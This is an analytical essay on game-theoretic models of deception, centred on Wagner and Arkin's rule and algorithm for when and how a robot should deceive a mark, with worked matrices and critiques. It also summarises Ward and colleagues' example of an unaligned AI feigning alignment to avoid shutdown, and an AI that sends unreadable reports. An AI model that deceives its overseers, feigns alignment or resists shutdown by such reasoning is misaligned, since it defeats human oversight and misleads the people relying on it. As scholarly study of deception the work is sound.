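# When an Agent Should Deceive: Interdependence Theory, Game Theory and the Limits of Predefined Payoffs

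## What a model of deception has to decide

A game-theoretic model of deception formally describes an encounter in which one party, the deceiver, considers sending a false signal to mislead another, the mark. The modeller assigns a number to what each side gains or loses from every pair of choices, works out what the mark will do with and without the false signal, and asks whether the difference justifies the deceiver's effort. Economists have built such models for bargaining, military analysts for feints, computer scientists for network defence, and roboticists for machines that may have to hide. In many of these models, the numbers are predefined payoffs, meaning that the designer sets them before the interaction starts and experience does not change them.

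### A robot, a soldier and two hiding places

Wagner and Arkin (2009), two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, imagine a military base on the point of being overrun. A robot carrying valuable hardware and information can hide in area 1 or area 2, and an enemy soldier chooses which of the two to search. They give the situation these numbers:

| | Robot hides in area 1 | Robot hides in area 2 |
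|---|---|---|
| **Soldier searches area 1** | soldier 18, robot 2 | soldier 2, robot 18 |
| **Soldier searches area 2** | soldier 2, robot 18 | soldier 18, robot 2 |

Each payoff in this matrix is a reward minus a cost, in no particular unit. The two numbers in every cell add up to 20, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

The soldier cannot see the robot, so he has to act on a belief, which gives a probability that the robot is in each area. If he gives area 1 probability p, searching it brings him 18p + 2(1 − p) on average, and searching area 2 brings him 2p + 18(1 − p). Searching area 1 is better for him whenever p is above one half. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the most on average, given what it believes. If the soldier has no clue, p is one half, and he can expect 10 from either search. The robot can also expect 10.

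Now the robot hides in area 1 and leaves muddy tracks to area 2. Suppose the tracks lower p to 0.2. Area 1 is then worth 5.2 to the soldier and area 2 is worth 14.8, so he goes to area 2 and the robot gets 18.

Wagner and Arkin describe this with two matrices. The true matrix contains the actual payoffs, which the deceiver knows. The induced matrix is the one the deceiver wants the mark to believe, with the 18s and 2s swapped. A game theorist would more likely leave the payoffs alone and say that the tracks changed p. The soldier ends up in area 2 either way, but separate matrices are useful when the parties disagree about more than a location. Hypergame theory lets each player have a different game in mind. Davis (2016) gives an example in *Deception in Game Theory*, a survey written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Two people are each choosing between films A and B and would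 like to see the same one. The second person also knows of film C, which the first has never heard of, and prefers it whether or not the first comes along.

Film C is a dominant action for the second person, meaning that it is best whatever the other person does. Neither party has a dominant action in the hiding game, but a small change would give the soldier one. If area 1 also held a fuel dump worth 20 to him, searching there would bring him 38 if the robot was there and 22 if it was in area 2. Searching area 2 would bring him 2 or 18 in the same two cases. He would therefore search area 1 whatever he believed about the robot, and the tracks would not affect his choice.

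The last tool is equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. No pair of fixed choices qualifies in the hiding game. If the robot always hides in area 1 the soldier learns to look there, and then the robot does better to move. What does qualify is for both to choose at random, half and half, which gives each an average of 10. (John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.)

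The muddy tracks also stop helping the robot at equilibrium. A soldier who knows that the robot always lays its trail away from itself will search the other area. The robot could respond by sometimes laying an honest trail, but the process settles only when tracks carry no information and the soldier ignores them. Both are then back at 10. The tracks are therefore worth 8 points if the soldier trusts them and nothing otherwise, though the payoff matrix is the same either way.

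### Classifying a situation and solving it

Wagner and Arkin took their matrix from game theory and interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that John Thibaut and Harold Kelley founded in 1959 with *The Social Psychology of Groups*. In *Introduction*, from a later book on the theory, Machia quotes the 1959 book's first lines, which say that Thibaut and Kelley wanted to see how the findings of social psychology would look when arranged around a few simple assumptions, with more added only when necessary. Kelley and Thibaut published a fuller statement of the theory in 1978. According to the handbook chapter *Interdependence theory*, it let researchers study trust and distrust, love and commitment, and conflict by analyzing how situations are structured.

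Both traditions represent an encounter as a table of what each party gets from each pair of actions (psychologists say "outcome" where economists say "payoff"), but they use the table differently. Interdependence theorists use it to classify situations. They treat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating though both would gain from cooperation, as one type of situation, whether it occurs in a bank robbery or in the trenches of the First World War. They place each type along a few dimensions, two of which matter most for deception. Interdependence is how much one party's payoffs depend on the other's choice, and correspondence is how far the two parties' payoffs rise and fall together. Interdependence theorists also allow that people may act on payoffs other than those given in the table, for instance because they care how the other person fares.

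A game theorist solves the table by working out which strategies the players will adopt if each responds as well as it can to the other. The solution is a prediction, and it depends on additional assumptions about what each player believes and how it interprets signals.

The hiding game shows why a model of deception needs more than a classification of the situation. The classification strongly favours deception, because the robot's fate depends on the soldier's choice and their interests are opposed. Yet if both players are fully rational, the tracks achieve nothing. Wagner and Arkin call their situational conditions necessary but not sufficient, because the robot must also be able to produce a signal that influences the mark in its favour. Classification alone can, however, rule deception out. In a game Davis constructs, neither player's payoff depends on what the other does, so deception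 is pointless however gullible the mark is.

### What counts as deception

Writers on the subject do not agree on what deception is. Wagner and Arkin adopt the definition given by the psychologists Charles Bond and Michael Robinson (1988), "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". It requires neither intention nor awareness, so it can cover both robots and insects. In a longer article, *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin break the definition into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the mark receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the mark does. Their example is a grasshopper with the colour and shape of rock and moss. A predator looks, concludes that there is no grasshopper, and does not strike. Deception can fail at any step. For example, colour camouflage does not work against a robot that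 sees in infrared, because the robot does not receive the false signal.

The economists Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, emphasize the target's reasoning. An earlier working paper, *Towards a theory of deception*, defines deception as choosing one's actions so that others draw "erroneous inferences", and then profiting from their mistakes. The targets know only how others behave on average across groups of situations. This knowledge is correct but incomplete, and because the targets draw the simplest conclusion that fits it, a clever opponent can mislead them without asserting anything false. Wagner and Arkin did not adopt this definition because it leaves out the passive, unintended deception that biologists describe.

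Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates three things that the other definitions run together. A lie is a matter of words alone: the message has an accepted meaning, and what it means is not the case. Deception is a matter of belief. A message m is deceptive if some other available message n would have left the mark closer to the truth. In symbols, write μ(m) for the mark's beliefs after m. Then m is deceptive if

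μ(m) = p · μ(n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all, and μ(n) gives it at least some. The beliefs after m are those after n, diluted with error. Damage, finally, is a matter of consequences: another message would have led the mark to a decision that was better for the mark.

The three do not always occur together. A seller's inflated claims are lies, but they deceive nobody if every buyer discounts them. A true statement can deceive, and a doctor who withholds a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient for the patient's own good. A mark who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it, as with the soldier who has stopped trusting tracks. The muddy trail deceives and harms a soldier who trusts it, but it is not strictly a lie, since footprints have no agreed meaning in a language.

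Sobel reports that philosophers mostly add a requirement of intention, so that to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) tested only behaviour, because it is contentious whether artificial agents have beliefs or intentions. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive the mark about a fact if two conditions hold in equilibrium. The agent's conduct influences the mark's decision but would not if the mark could observe the fact directly, and the mark decides differently than it would have if it had observed the fact. The paper left intention as a refinement for later work. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), also led by Ward, then offered a formal definition of deception grounded in the philosophical literature.

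One of the examples from 2022, adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is deception under some of the definitions but not others. There is a 50% chance that a diamond is in a vault. An AI system can see whether it is there, and a human has to guess after reading the system's report. The system earns 1 for a report in exact coordinates, which no human can read, and 0 for a plain "diamond" or "no diamond". So it always sends coordinates, and the human is right half the time.

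| Definition | What it requires | Is the unreadable report deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson | a false communication that benefits the communicator | No: the report is accurate |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | an action chosen to exploit wrong inferences | No: the system gains nothing from a wrong guess |
| Sobel | another message would have left the mark closer to the truth | Yes, though it is no lie |
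| Ward and colleagues, 2022 | the mark would act differently if it saw the truth | Yes |
| Philosophers' usual definition | an intention to cause a false belief | No: the human's ignorance is a side effect |

(The verdict under Sobel's definition assumes that the human would have taken a plain "diamond" at face value.) The definitions split differently on the grasshopper, which deceives by Bond and Robinson's standard but not by the philosophers'.

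Much of this dispute is irrelevant to an agent that calculates whether to deceive. If it sends a false signal because it has worked out that it will benefit from the mark's mistake, it already intends to deceive in any sense that matters to the calculation. Bond and Robinson's idea of benefit still needs to be made precise by specifying what the benefit is measured against.

### When a lie pays

The natural comparison is with honesty. A lie pays only if it changes the mark's choice, if the new choice is better for the deceiver than the one honesty would bring, and if the gain exceeds the cost of lying. "Lie" here covers any false signal, footprints included. Write a(lie) for the mark's choice after the false signal and a(honest) for its choice after the deceiver's best honest course, which may be to stay silent. Let u be the deceiver's payoff from the mark's choice, averaged where the choice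 is uncertain, and c the cost of lying. The criterion is then

a(lie) ≠ a(honest) and u(a(lie)) − u(a(honest)) > c.

The inequality implies the first condition, since a lie that doesn't change the mark's choice gains nothing. Stating the first condition separately is still useful, because a model with the right payoffs can mispredict whether the mark will react.

The robot's best honest option is to leave no tracks, which is worth 10. A false trail is worth 18 if it fools the soldier, so the robot gains from laying one as long as the effort takes less than 8 off that payoff.

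In games of common interest, the apparent benefit of a lie depends on whether it is compared with silence or with honesty. Davis points out that when two people want only to coordinate, a false signal can bring them together as well as a true one. Such a lie looks beneficial compared with silence, but it gains nothing over telling the truth.

In Ward and colleagues' main example, a liar loses something by lying. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human wishes or unaligned, and only the system knows which it is. It can help or refuse to help, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, refusing if unaligned) and −1 for acting against it. It also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if the human shuts it down. The human gets 1 for the right decision about shutdown and −1 for the wrong one. Suppose the human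 shuts down any system that refuses to help. An unaligned system that honestly refuses gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it pretends to be aligned and helps, it gets −1 + 10 = 9. Pretending lowers its payoff by 2, but staying on raises it by 20, so the system does better by lying.

In the resulting equilibrium, every system helps and the human never shuts one down, but a small change in the mix of types could break it. When the two types are equally common, a human who learns nothing from the system's behaviour averages 0 whether he shuts down all of them or none. If unaligned systems were even slightly more common, he would do better to shut down every system that helped, and pretending would no longer change his choice.

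Deception can have several kinds of cost. In one model that Sobel discusses, the sender loses more the further the message departs from the truth. In war the cost is mostly in resources. Davis quotes Clausewitz's warning that a convincing sham action takes a great deal of time and effort, and that the troops it ties up may be missing where the army needs them. Deception can also fail. Suppose the soldier falls for the tracks with probability q, and otherwise sees through them and goes straight to area 1, where the robot gets only 2. Leaving the trail is then better than silence only if 18q + 2(1 − q) − c > 10. With a cost of 2, q has to be above 0.625. Davis found that few game-theoretic studies of deception counted the cost, and that none measured the risk that the target sees through the trick and exploits it.

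Three questions follow from the criterion, and they apply to every model of this kind.

1. Does the lie change the mark's choice? It does not if the mark has a dominant action, ignores the signal or never receives it.
2. To what does it change? A mark who stops doing one thing has to do something else, and the deceiver needs to predict what. The soldier might follow the tracks, or take them as proof that a robot is nearby and call for help.
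3. Where do the payoffs come from?

The third gets the least attention in the models themselves. Davis, drawing on the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, notes that in real conflicts it may be impossible to determine the actual payoffs. Wagner and Arkin say they chose the values of plus and minus 10 arbitrarily in a later version of the hiding game with three corridors. The choice doesn't affect predictions of where the soldier looks, since any larger and smaller number would send him to the same place, but it can affect whether deceiving him is worthwhile. If 12 and 8 replace 18 and 2 in the original matrix, the soldier's best response to every belief stays the same and the tracks still fool him. But the robot's gain over silence falls from 8 to 2, so a trail that reduces its payoff by 5 is no longer worth laying.

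## Wagner and Arkin's rule for when a robot should deceive

Wagner and Arkin wrote their rule for robots that will occasionally need to deceive and so must recognise when to do it. They did not write it for robots built for covert operations, which might deceive constantly, or for robots in the many other jobs where they should never deceive. The rule reduces a payoff matrix to two numbers and returns a yes or a no. It appeared in 2009, and their 2011 article repeats it with one change.

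Wagner and Arkin start from the two parts of Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, falsehood and benefit. They argue that the deceiver can benefit only if its payoffs depend on what the mark does. The communication has to be false only if the two parties are in conflict, because a true message would serve them both if they wanted the same things. Deception therefore belongs in situations where interdependence is high and correspondence is low. The rest of the rule describes how to measure these two properties.

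### Reducing a matrix to α and β

The measures are older than the rule. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, took both formulas from Kelley and Thibaut's 1978 book and used them to help a robot decide how much to consider its partner's payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma shows how they work. Wagner and Arkin give it these numbers:

| | Mark cooperates | Mark defects |
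|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | robot 8, mark 8 | robot 0, mark 12 |
| **Robot defects** | robot 12, mark 0 | robot 4, mark 4 |

Take the robot's four payoffs first. They yield three differences:

- Own control (BC) is the effect of the robot's own choice. It averages 4 if it cooperates (8 and 0) and 8 if it defects (12 and 4), so BC = 4 − 8 = −4.
- Partner control (PC) is the effect of the mark's choice. The robot averages 10 if the mark cooperates and 2 if the mark defects, so PC = 10 − 2 = 8.
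- Joint control (JC) is the effect of the two choices matching. The robot averages 6 when they match (8 and 4) and 6 when they differ (0 and 12), so JC = 0.

This step loses no information, because each of the robot's payoffs equals its overall average, 6, plus or minus half of each difference. For example, its payoff for mutual cooperation is 6 − 2 + 4 + 0 = 8.

Interdependence, α, is the share of the variation that the robot does not control alone:

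α = (PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²)

The ratio here is 64/80, or 0.8. It ranges from 0, when the mark's choice makes no difference to the robot, to 1, when the robot's own choice makes no difference on average.

Correspondence, β, needs the mark's three differences as well. Written with primes, they give

β = 2(BC·PC′ + PC·BC′ + JC·JC′) / (BC² + PC² + JC² + BC′² + PC′² + JC′²)

The first product compares the effect of the robot's choice on the robot with its effect on the mark. The second does the same for the mark's choice, and the third for the match between the two choices. A product is negative when what helps one party hurts the other. The dilemma is symmetric, so the mark's differences equal the robot's, and β = 2(−32 − 32 + 0)/160 = −0.8.

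The 2008 paper's example is a chemical spill, where an autonomous robot cleans up hazards and a person steers a second robot that rescues victims. If each robot can do its job alone, PC and JC are both zero for the autonomous robot, and α is 0. If victims need cleaning before anyone can move them, neither robot gets anything unless both choose the same task. In that case, with five hazards and two victims, α is about 0.8 and β about 0.7, which means the autonomous robot depends heavily on its partner and their interests don't conflict.

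The hiding game lies at the opposite extreme. Neither side's choice matters on average, and the outcomes depend only on whether the soldier searches where the robot is. For the robot, BC = 0, PC = 0 and JC = −16. The soldier's values are the same except that JC′ = 16, so α = 1 and β = −1.

### The thresholds and the five situations

The robot builds the matrix from its models of itself and of the mark, and it can fill in those models from experience. It then computes α and β, and the situation warrants deception if α > k1 and β < k2. The algorithm also computes two other coordinates, which describe how the parties influence each other and whether one has more influence, but the rule does not use them. The designer picks k1 and k2 for the application. In 2009 Wagner and Arkin used 0.66 and −0.33.

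They tried the rule on five standard situations. In the table below, the robot's payoff comes first in each pair, and "defect" means the less cooperative action, which is the risky one in Chicken.

| Situation | Both cooperate | Only robot defects | Only mark defects | Both defect | α | β | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no |
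| Competitive | 6, 6 | 12, 0 | 0, 12 | 6, 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | yes |
| Trust | 12, 12 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 8 | 12, 0 | 0, 12 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | yes |
| Chicken | 8, 8 | 12, 4 | 4, 12 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | yes/no |

Wagner and Arkin find that the rule's verdicts match everyday experience. Teammates seldom deceive each other, while poker depends on deception. Lending a friend money is a Trust situation and does not call for deception. They describe this as preliminary evidence that the rule selects many of the situations in which people deceive, though they compare its verdicts with their own sense of what people do.

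The Competitive situation has an α of 0.5, which is below the original k1 threshold of 0.66, so the rule as first published gives a no where the table has a yes. The 2011 article removes this contradiction by lowering k1 to 0.49. But all five situations have an α of at least 0.5, so they all pass the test for interdependence at the new threshold, and β alone decides the verdicts. The table is therefore no longer evidence that the rule needs α.

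The value is 0.5 because the robot's choice and the mark's choice each change the robot's payoff by 6 in the Competitive situation, so each accounts for half the variation. Any other equal amounts would give the same value. A designer who wants the rule to cover plain competition of this kind has to set k1 below 0.5, but the theory of deception doesn't give a more exact value.

Wagner and Arkin had earlier divided the same space at different cut-offs. *A Framework for Situation-based Social Interaction*, a 2006 conference paper, used 0.8 for interdependence and −0.6 for correspondence, values they had tuned to raise the robot's payoff. In 2008 they used 0.75 and 0, then compared nine simple ways of choosing an action on 1,000 random matrices from each region, with payoffs between 0 and 24. Where interdependence was high and interests conflicted, taking the action with the highest guaranteed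 payoff did best, averaging 14.79 against 14.27 for pursuing the highest payoff, though the margins of error overlap. Deception was not among the nine, but the comparison is a reminder that a dependent robot facing an opponent has options other than lying.

### Trust and Chicken

Trust and Chicken have the same α and β but different verdicts in the table. Under the rule, both verdicts should be a plain no, since 0.2 is well above −0.33.

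In Trust, a party does best to match the other's choice, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. In Chicken, it does best to do the opposite, taking the risk if the other plays safe and playing safe if the other takes the risk. The sign of joint control (JC) reflects this difference. Both games have BC = 0 and PC = 8 for each party, but JC is 4 in Trust and −4 in Chicken. The sign is lost in β, which contains only the product of the two parties' JCs, and that product is 16 in both games. The other two coordinates are also the same, so no choice of thresholds could separate these two matrices.

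Wagner and Arkin explain the "yes/no" by saying that the verdict on Chicken depends on how much the risky action can bring compared with the safe one. This is true of other Chicken games. Suppose a player gets 12 for taking the risk against a safe player, 4 when both play safe, 1 for playing safe against a risk-taker, and 0 in a collision. Then α is 0.86, β is −0.36, and the rule gives a yes.

But the payoffs in Trust can be changed in the same way. Suppose mutual cooperation brings each party 12, defecting on a cooperator 11, mutual defection 7, and cooperating with a defector 0. The situation is still Trust, with α at 0.90 and β at −0.36, and under the rule the robot should again deceive. Yet the robot's best possible result is mutual cooperation, which it can reach by honestly signalling that it will cooperate, so lying could not get it a better result.

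### A thousand random matrices

Wagner and Arkin also tested whether a robot that follows the rule earns more. They filled 1,000 matrices with random payoffs and presented each to two simulated agents, which had two nameless actions apiece and chose whichever maximised their own payoff. There were three conditions:

1. In the control condition, both agents chose from the true matrix.
2. In the second, the deceiver applied the rule. Where it returned a yes, the deceiver created an induced matrix. The mark chose from that, while the deceiver chose from the true one.
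3. The third was the same except that the deception worked only 80% of the time. Otherwise the mark chose from the true matrix.

Under the rule, deception was warranted in 191 of the matrices (19.1%). The deceiver's average payoff was significantly higher in both deception conditions than in the control (p < 0.01), and the whole difference came from those matrices.

(The figure of 19.1% does not reveal which threshold the simulation used. If payoffs come from a bell curve, the rule should select about 17% of matrices with k1 at 0.66 and about 21% with k1 at 0.49. A sample of 1,000 can easily stray by two points.)

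Wagner and Arkin concede that the experiment may look trivial, since their definition of deception already includes a benefit to the deceiver. They defend it by saying that nobody knew how large the benefit would be, how often a robot would have to deceive to get it, or how much smaller it would be if deception sometimes failed.

The simulation could not have found much on the last of these. When a deception fails in the third condition, both agents choose from the true matrix, as they do in the control. The deceiver loses only the gain that deception would have brought, so its expected gain is four fifths of that from perfect deception. The hiding robot would lose more, since a soldier who sees through its false tracks leaves it worse off than if it had given no signal.

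The larger assumption is that the deceiver can make the mark believe a false matrix. When the rule calls for deception, the simulation just gives the mark the wrong numbers, without tracks, sensors or any attempt at persuasion. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge this at the end of the experiment: "Clearly this assumption is not as yet justified." They responded with a hide-and-seek robot that has to choose an actual false signal.

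Giving the robot the power to control the mark's choice also makes it hard to credit the rule with the result. Deception carries no penalty in the simulation, and in the second condition it never fails. A robot that ignored the rule and used its power on every matrix could always lead the mark to whichever action suited the robot best, including the one the mark would have taken anyway. It need never do worse than the rule-following robot and would sometimes do better. The experiment therefore shows that controlling the mark's choice benefits the robot. To show that the rule picks the right occasions, Wagner and Arkin would have needed another control, such as a robot that deceives in 191 matrices chosen at random. They did not run that experiment, but the rule would probably beat random choice, because a mark left to itself is more likely to hurt the deceiver when their interests conflict.

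The meaning of "maximised" is also somewhat unclear, because an action's payoff depends on what the other party does. In Wagner and Arkin's 2006 paper, a robot that maximises its payoff picks the action with the greatest potential payoff for itself. Wagner (2016), in *Lies and Deception*, defines a similar strategy as one that does not consider the partner. Two such agents playing Chicken would both choose the action that could pay 12, and both would get 0. If the simulated mark chose this way, it had no belief about the deceiver's move that a lie could change, so a lie could influence it only by giving it false payoffs.

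### When a yes does not help

Lying about payoffs is different from lying about a move, and the difference matters most in the two situations where the table has an unqualified yes. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the robot cooperates, the mark gets 12 by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If the robot defects, the mark gets 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In the Competitive situation, the corresponding payoffs are 12 and 6 if the robot cooperates, and 6 and 0 if it defects. Defecting is therefore the mark's dominant action in both situations, so a rational mark will defect even if it is convinced that the robot will cooperate.

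The same thing happens in the hiding game with the fuel dump, where the soldier searches area 1 regardless of the tracks. The robot's own payoffs have not changed, and α is still 1. For the soldier, BC′ is now 20 and JC′ is still 16, which gives

β = 2(−16 × 16) / (16² + 20² + 16²) = −512/912 ≈ −0.56.

Under the rule, the robot should still deceive. The rule measures how much the robot would gain or lose if the mark chose differently, relative to other sources of variation in the robot's outcomes, and whether the two sides' interests conflict. Neither α nor β measures whether any belief the mark might hold about the robot could change the mark's choice.

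A lie about the mark's own payoffs can still work. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 4 more to the mark than cooperating, whatever the robot does. If the robot makes the mark expect a penalty of more than 4 for defecting, the mark cooperates, and the robot defects and gets 12 instead of 4. In the fuel-dump game, the robot could try to convince the soldier that the dump is empty, and then lay the tracks. But muddy footprints give the soldier no information about fuel. If the robot can deceive only by leaving a trail, it can't act on a recommendation to deceive that depends on a different lie.

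Wagner and Arkin have an answer to this objection, since they call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. On this reading, meeting the conditions only justifies a further check, and the robot would discover the mark's dominant action at the next step, when it found that no available signal changed the mark's choice. This is a fair defence of the conditions as a preliminary filter, but it does not support the stronger claim in their conclusions that a situation's α and β can determine whether a robot should act deceptively.

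### When a no is wrong

If the conditions are necessary, they must hold whenever deception benefits the robot. Chicken, with the numbers in the table, is a counterexample. In the mixed equilibrium, each party chooses either action with probability one half and averages 6. Suppose the robot falsely signals that it has irrevocably committed itself to the risky action. A mark that believes the signal plays safe, and the robot takes the risk and gets 12, so it gains 6 by lying in a situation where β is 0.2. The lie is dangerous, because both get 0 if the mark disbelieves the signal and also takes the risk, but that is a reason to estimate the lie's chance of success, which β does not measure.

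The interdependence measure can also lead the rule to reject a deception that would benefit the robot. If the robot in the prisoner's dilemma gets an extra 20 whenever it defects, its own control rises from −4 to −24, while partner control stays at 8, so α falls from 0.8 to 64/640, or 0.1. That is too low for the rule to permit deception under any of the thresholds. Yet tricking the mark into cooperating would still gain the robot 8, by raising its payoff from 24 to 32. Because α is a share, it falls when the robot has more at stake in its own choice, even if the mark's choice matters just as much as before.

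Wagner's later work gives some reason to doubt the premise that a false message implies conflict. Wagner had a small humanoid robot, the NAO, look at a playing card while a person guessed its colour. The robot then announced whether the guess was right, without having to show the card. In the cooperative version, both got 10 points if the person believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise. Over 20 rounds the robot lied every time the guess was wrong, whether its programming favoured its own points or the person's. It had no concept of a lie and made the false statements because they led to more points.

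That lie is a false communication that benefits the communicator by 20 points, so it meets Bond and Robinson's definition even though the parties' interests are perfectly aligned. Wagner avoids this conclusion by reserving the term "deceptive lie" for a lie that benefits the liar and leaves the hearer worse off. This excludes polite lies, which he says suit both parties, and white lies, which help the hearer and barely affect the liar. The restriction restores the link between deception and conflict, but it adds a requirement that the original definition did not contain. The 2009 rule would not help a robot decide whether to tell a polite lie.

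### Changing the units

In the usual game-theoretic treatment, a party's payoffs have no natural unit. If every number in the mark's half of the matrix is five times as large, the mark has the same best response to every belief, just as a shopper has the same favourite whether the prices are in pounds or pence. Yet β changes. Multiply the mark's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 5, and BC′ becomes −20 and PC′ becomes 40:

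β = 2(−4 × 40 + 8 × −20) / (80 + 2,000) = −640/2,080 ≈ −0.31.

When k2 is −0.33, the verdict changes from yes to no, as it does with any scaling factor above about 4.6. The robot's payoffs and the mark's behavior are unchanged, and the same false signals still work. The condition therefore cannot be necessary, since it stops holding when someone writes the same preferences in smaller units.

Wagner and Arkin remark in the 2008 paper that the actual values in a matrix often matter less than how the cells compare, since a robot usually needs to know only which action has the highest payoff. Wagner likewise calls the numbers in his matrices arbitrary and considers only the differences between actions important. Both remarks hold for choosing an action, but α and β depend on the sizes of the differences, and β also compares those sizes across two parties. A designer who fills in the numbers casually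 may therefore determine by accident whether the rule calls for deception.

For β there is a simple repair. Replace its denominator and the 2 in front with the product of the two parties' separate totals:

r = (BC·PC′ + PC·BC′ + JC·JC′) / (√(BC² + PC² + JC²) × √(BC′² + PC′² + JC′²))

This is the ordinary correlation between the two parties' payoffs across the four cells. It equals β when both sides' payoffs vary equally, as they do in all five situations in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, it stays at −0.8 whatever units are used to measure the mark's payoffs.

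No repair of this kind would let the robot work out whether a lie gains more than it loses. The original hiding game and the milder version with payoffs of 12 and 8 both have α = 1 and β = −1, but laying a trail that reduces the robot's payoff by 5 is worthwhile only in the original. The rule has no term for that loss, and α and β are ratios, so the robot couldn't compare them with it. It has to use the payoffs themselves to calculate what the lie would gain, then subtract the loss.

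### Comparing the rule with people

Wagner and Arkin write that finding out how well the rule's selections correlate with people's would require psychological experiments. Such experiments could test whether the rule describes when humans think deception is called for, and could help a designer choose thresholds. They could not resolve the problems with dominance and units, which concern whether deception would increase the robot's payoff.

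In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette (2016) ran a study of this type on a companion set of conditions. They used the same framework to work out when a situation demands trust, then asked people to judge either written stories or mazes. The subjects' judgements correlated with the predictions at 0.592 in one experiment and 0.406 in the other. Wagner and Robinette consider these correlations strong for research on human subjects. Squaring them suggests that the predictions account for roughly 35% and 16% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the variation had other sources.

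The conditions for trust also have a different structure. In Wagner and Robinette's example, an investor who hands over money ends up with 15 or 0, depending on what the other party does, and an investor who keeps it has 10 regardless. Among other things, they require that trust bring more than not trusting if the other party honours it, and less if the other party breaks it. Since 15 > 10 > 0, investing is best with an honest partner and keeping the money is best with a dishonest one, so the investor cannot have a dominant action.

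The deception rule could borrow this idea. Before lying about its own move, the robot would check that the mark's best response depends on which action the robot takes. It does in the hiding game, Trust and Chicken, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, the Competitive situation or the hiding game with the fuel dump. The check uses only the mark's payoffs, which the robot already has in its matrix, and compares them only with one another, so their units don't affect the result.

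## The hide-and-seek robot: predicting what the searcher will do

In the simulation with a thousand random matrices, the deceiver could make the mark believe whatever payoffs it liked. A real robot can only leave tracks, make a noise or give off heat, and it has to work out what the mark will conclude. Wagner and Arkin address this problem in the second half of their 2011 article. They argue that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its mark for a deception to work. They tested this with a hiding robot (the deceiver) and a searching robot (the mark), first in software and then with real machines.

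### From an induced matrix to a signal

The algorithm goes ahead only if the α and β test has returned a yes. It then has four steps:

1. Find the mark's action that would leave the deceiver with the lowest payoff. For a robot in the left corridor, that is a search of the left corridor.
2. Build the induced matrix by subtracting a constant k1 from the mark's payoff for that action and adding a constant k2 to its payoff for every other action.
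3. For each false signal that the robot can produce, predict the matrix the mark would have in mind after perceiving it.
4. Send the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the induced one.

(The symbols are an accident of notation. In the α and β test k1 and k2 are thresholds, and here they are amounts of payoff.)

Suppose there are two corridors, and a searcher gets 10 for looking where the robot is and −10 for looking where it isn't. If the robot is on the left, the true payoffs are 10 for searching left and −10 for searching right. With both constants, k1 and k2, set to 20, left falls to −10 and right rises to 10, so the empty corridor looks as good as the occupied one really is. The true gap between the two actions is 20, so any k1 and k2 that add up to more than 20 reverse the order. Wagner and Arkin point out that the constants can also be too large, because none of the robot's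 signals could make the mark believe the resulting matrix. They suggest that a robot might derive the constants from experience with similar situations, but in their experiments they set both to 20.

With three corridors, no belief about the robot's location can produce the induced matrix exactly. If the robot is on the left, the matrix gives the searcher 10 in the centre and 10 on the right, though the robot can't be in both. A trail to either corridor comes equally close, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one. This doesn't matter if the robot only wants to stay hidden. But if it had left its charger in the centre corridor, and losing the charger would hurt the robot without benefiting the searcher, it should lay the trail to the right. The algorithm adds the same k2 to both actions, so the induced matrix doesn't reflect this preference.

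Wagner and Arkin first measured how close the two matrices were by the straight-line distance between them, which gave every cell the same weight whether or not it affected the mark's choice. They then switched to comparing the average payoff of each of the mark's actions, because the measure needed to reflect whether the two matrices would lead the mark to do the same thing.

Even so, the closest signal may be useless. In the fuel-dump game, with the robot in area 1, the soldier's true payoffs are 38 for searching area 1 and 2 for searching area 2. With constants of 20, the targets are 18 and 22. Tracks that lower the probability of area 1 to 0.2 would leave him expecting 25.2 from area 1 and 14.8 from area 2. Without tracks he would expect 30 and 10, which is further from the targets. The robot would therefore lay the false trail, but the soldier would still search area 1. A strict limit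 on how far the predicted matrix may be from the induced one would prevent this, but Wagner and Arkin don't set one. Their algorithm also doesn't check whether a signal would change the mark's best response.

### What the searcher infers

Step 3 requires the robot to predict how a piece of evidence will change the mark's beliefs. Wagner and Arkin call this arguably the hardest part of deception between people. Their robot makes the prediction with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of what causes what, with probabilities for each link. The cause here is the robot's location, X. It has three effects that a searcher might detect: a heat signature (H), a sound (S) and tracks (T), each of them in the left, centre or right corridor. Wagner and Arkin assume that both robots know that the location causes the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

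P(X | H, S, T) ∝ P(X) · P(H | X) · P(S | X) · P(T | X),

where ∝ means that the values for the three corridors still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

In the article's example, heat, sound and tracks all point to the right corridor. The network gives a probability of 0.931 for the right corridor and 0.0345 for each of the other two. These figures follow if all three corridors start out equally likely and each cue is three times as likely to appear on the right when the robot is there as when it is elsewhere. Together, the three cues then favor the right corridor over each of the others by 27 to 1, so its probability is 27/(27 + 1 + 1), or 0.931. On the same assumptions, a single cue would give 0.6.

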